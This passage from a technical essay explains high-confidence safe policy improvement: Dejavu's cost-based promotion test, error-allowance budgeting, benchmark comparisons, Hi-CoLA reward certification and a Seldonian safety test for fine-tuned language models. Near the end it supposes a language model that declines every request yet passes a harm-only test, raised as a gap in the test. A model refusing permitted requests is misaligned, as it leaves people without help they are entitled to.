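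The upper bound assumes an ideal stake, which depends on the unknown slack and standard deviation. Dejavu has to estimate its stakes as the data arrive, so only the lower bound is certain to apply to it.

The requirement can be strict. In the experiment with a limit of 5, the maximum was about 272. The new policy needed a slack of at least 2.1, or a weighted cost below about 2.9, for a first test to pass within its 1,024 runs on average. The test therefore leaves some of the budget unused, much as SPiDR's penalty does, but more real data reduces the amount the test leaves unused.

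A poor simulator makes the test harder to pass. If it underestimates cost, a policy well below the cost limit in simulation has less slack in reality, or none. The engineer can compensate by training with a lower limit in simulation. With a useless simulator, every new policy would probably fail the test, and the old policy would stay in service.

### One error allowance for unlimited updates

Operators usually want to keep improving a policy, and every test adds another chance of error. The 2015 paper on HCPI includes Daedalus, a version that runs HCPI repeatedly, and gives 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

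Dejavu divides a total allowance α among all future tests. The tests against the first policy in service share half of α, those against its first replacement share a sixth, those against the next share a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to 1. In the experiments α was 0.075, so the first group of tests had 0.0375. The first test in that group used half of this, 0.01875. If that test failed, the next three used 0.0094, 0.0031 and 0.0016.

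When a new policy passes, Dejavu reuses that test's allowance for the first test of the next group. If the first test passes, for example, the next group starts with a test at 0.027. The proof allows this reuse whether or not the promoted policy is safe. If it is safe, its test made no error and the allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, the guarantee for the whole sequence has already failed, and a later error cannot make it fail again.

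Lowering the allowance α takes little extra data, because the number of runs grows only with ln(1/α). For a slack of 5, lowering α from 0.01875 to 0.0016 raises the lower bound on the number of runs from about 120 to about 190.

Theorem 5.1 states the result:

P( any policy ever deployed has C(π) > d ) ≤ α₀ + α

where α₀ limits the probability that the very first policy was unsafe. The theorem assumes that:

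- the cost of a step lies between 0 and a known maximum;
- the accumulated importance weights never exceed the cap;
- nobody trains or chooses a new policy using recordings or test results from the policy now in service;
- the first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own with error α₀;
- the recorded runs are independent, with a fixed distribution of starting states and fixed dynamics.

The assumption about training is awkward in practice. If a new policy fails the test because it would hit shelves in the loading bay, the engineer is not allowed to use that finding to design the next one until another policy has entered service. "Safe" also still refers only to the expected cost.

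### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with SPiDR, HCPI and constrained policy optimization (CPO) on three tasks. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a simulated runner must obey a speed limit. In PointGoal, a robot must reach goals without entering hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent must cross a grid while avoiding icy tiles. They used a second simulator in place of the real world and made the training simulator too optimistic, for example by giving the runner weaker motors than it would have in deployment. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and allowed a total error of 0.1, with 0.075 for the updates and 0.025 for the first policy.

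| Method | Average deployment steps used, HalfCheetahVelocity | Safety on the three tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | 9.6 million | Within the error allowance | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | None, apart from tuning | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | 9.9 million | Safe | Barely improved |
| CPO | 10 million | Often over the limit | Highest overall |

CPO learned directly in the deployment environment, and its theory only bounds how far each update can exceed the budget. HCPI had to use a fifth of the recordings to find candidate policies, whereas Dejavu could train in simulation and use all its recordings for testing.

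In the comparison with SPiDR, Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each deployment environment, which Dejavu did not need. They tried several penalty weights on three deployment seeds and chose among the safest by reward. These trials deployed untested policies, but SPiDR's zero in the table does not count them. On IcyLake, no policy could meet the penalised budget at the usual starting weight of 120, and they ended up using a weight of 5. Dejavu's higher reward also required millions of steps of real data. Collecting 9.6 million steps at 20 steps per second takes about five and a half days of continuous operation, which is little extra burden if the old policy is doing useful work anyway.

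Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm an error rate of 10%. A method that failed in 20% of sequences would still fail two or fewer times in 20 about a fifth of the time.

### What the promotion test leaves out

Dejavu needs a safe policy already in service, which a newly opened warehouse doesn't have. In HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation under a strict limit and then certified it on 256 of its own runs in the deployment environment. Those runs carried all the risks of a direct trial. SPiDR could supply a cautious first policy, and Dejavu could then handle the updates. Tangri and Calliess describe the two approaches as complementary.

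Runs can easily fail to be independent. A thousand runs by one robot on one afternoon share the same floor, battery and traffic, so they provide less information than a thousand runs spread over a year. Many machines also work continuously without returning to a starting state, a case that Tangri and Calliess leave to future work.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) compares how a new policy and a known safe one would perform at a future time, after the environment's dynamics have changed. In one experiment, its algorithm almost never ran a policy that was worse than the safe one. The paper measures safety by reward, so applying the idea to a cost budget would take further work.

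The promotion test also does not measure reward. Suppose the simulator overstates how quickly the robot can turn, and a new policy relies on tight turns that take longer on the real floor. The policy may touch fewer shelves than the old one but make half as many deliveries. Dejavu would promote it, and Theorem 5.1 would still hold. Reward rose in the experiments because training in simulation happened to produce policies that worked better in deployment too.

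### Certifying reward against a baseline

The recordings contain rewards as well as costs, so an operator can test both. HCPI's original test provides the performance guarantee, a proved lower limit on the new policy's reward relative to that of the policy in service. This avoids the main difficulty of proving that a policy's reward is close to B, the best safe reward, because the test compares only two policies and the recordings already contain the old one's reward. If an operator required a new policy to pass both a cost test and a reward test, each with half the error allowance, the total probability of a wrong promotion would stay within the allowance.

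The certificate only guarantees that the new policy does at least as well as the old one. If the old policy earns 2.0 and the best safe policy earns 3.5, a new policy can pass with 2.0. Proving a small improvement also takes many runs, for the same reason that proving a small slack does.

Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-CoLA*, tried to make reward tests more productive. Their policy controls buses that follow a fixed route but can detour for passengers who request it, and the reward is the number of passengers served. HCPI's exact bound is slow to compute and gives a learning algorithm little indication of how to improve the policy. They therefore compute the bound for many small variations of the policy in service and train a neural network to predict it from a policy's parameters. The algorithm then changes the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stops before the policy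 moves too far from the one in service.

In simulation, Hi-CoLA raised average ridership in the worst 5% of cases from 57.1 to 63.5 passengers per hour, while Daedalus reached only 57.5. When the first policy chose detours at random, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4. The researchers also simulated a real bus route in Chicago.

The results are impressive, but the claim that the final policy is certified is too strong. A search for the highest predicted bound favours policies whose bound is too high by chance, or whose bound the network overestimates. HCPI sets data aside for a final test to prevent this, but Kang and colleagues describe no such test. Holding back some recordings and testing the final policy on them once would fix the problem.

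### Tests for language models

Chittepu and colleagues use a Seldonian algorithm to fine-tune language models under a limit on average harm. A new language model can answer held-out test prompts without any user seeing the answers, so their test measures the new model directly and needs no importance weights, even if the model is very different from the old one. A robot's new policy, in contrast, has to act in the world to produce new data.

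However, the measurement comes from the learned cost model. If that model misses some kind of harm, the test will miss it too, even with more test prompts. An inaccurate cost model can therefore make the safety claim wrong, whereas an inaccurate simulator in Dejavu only makes promotion slower.

The procedure never returned an unsafe model in the 30 trials, but every candidate passed the test, so the procedure never used its option to return no model. The trials are therefore better evidence for the cautious training than for the test's ability to catch a bad candidate. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five increasingly strict limits, once each. Their models met all five, while models trained with an average constraint and no safety test failed to meet the two strictest.

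If a candidate fails, the developer may go back to the base model. The theorem defines this outcome as safe, regardless of how the base model answers.

The test doesn't check helpfulness either. A model that declined every request would pass if the cost model scored refusals as harmless. Experimental results suggest that training with the safety test did not produce such a model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers more helpful than the comparison model's 55 times and less helpful 30 times.
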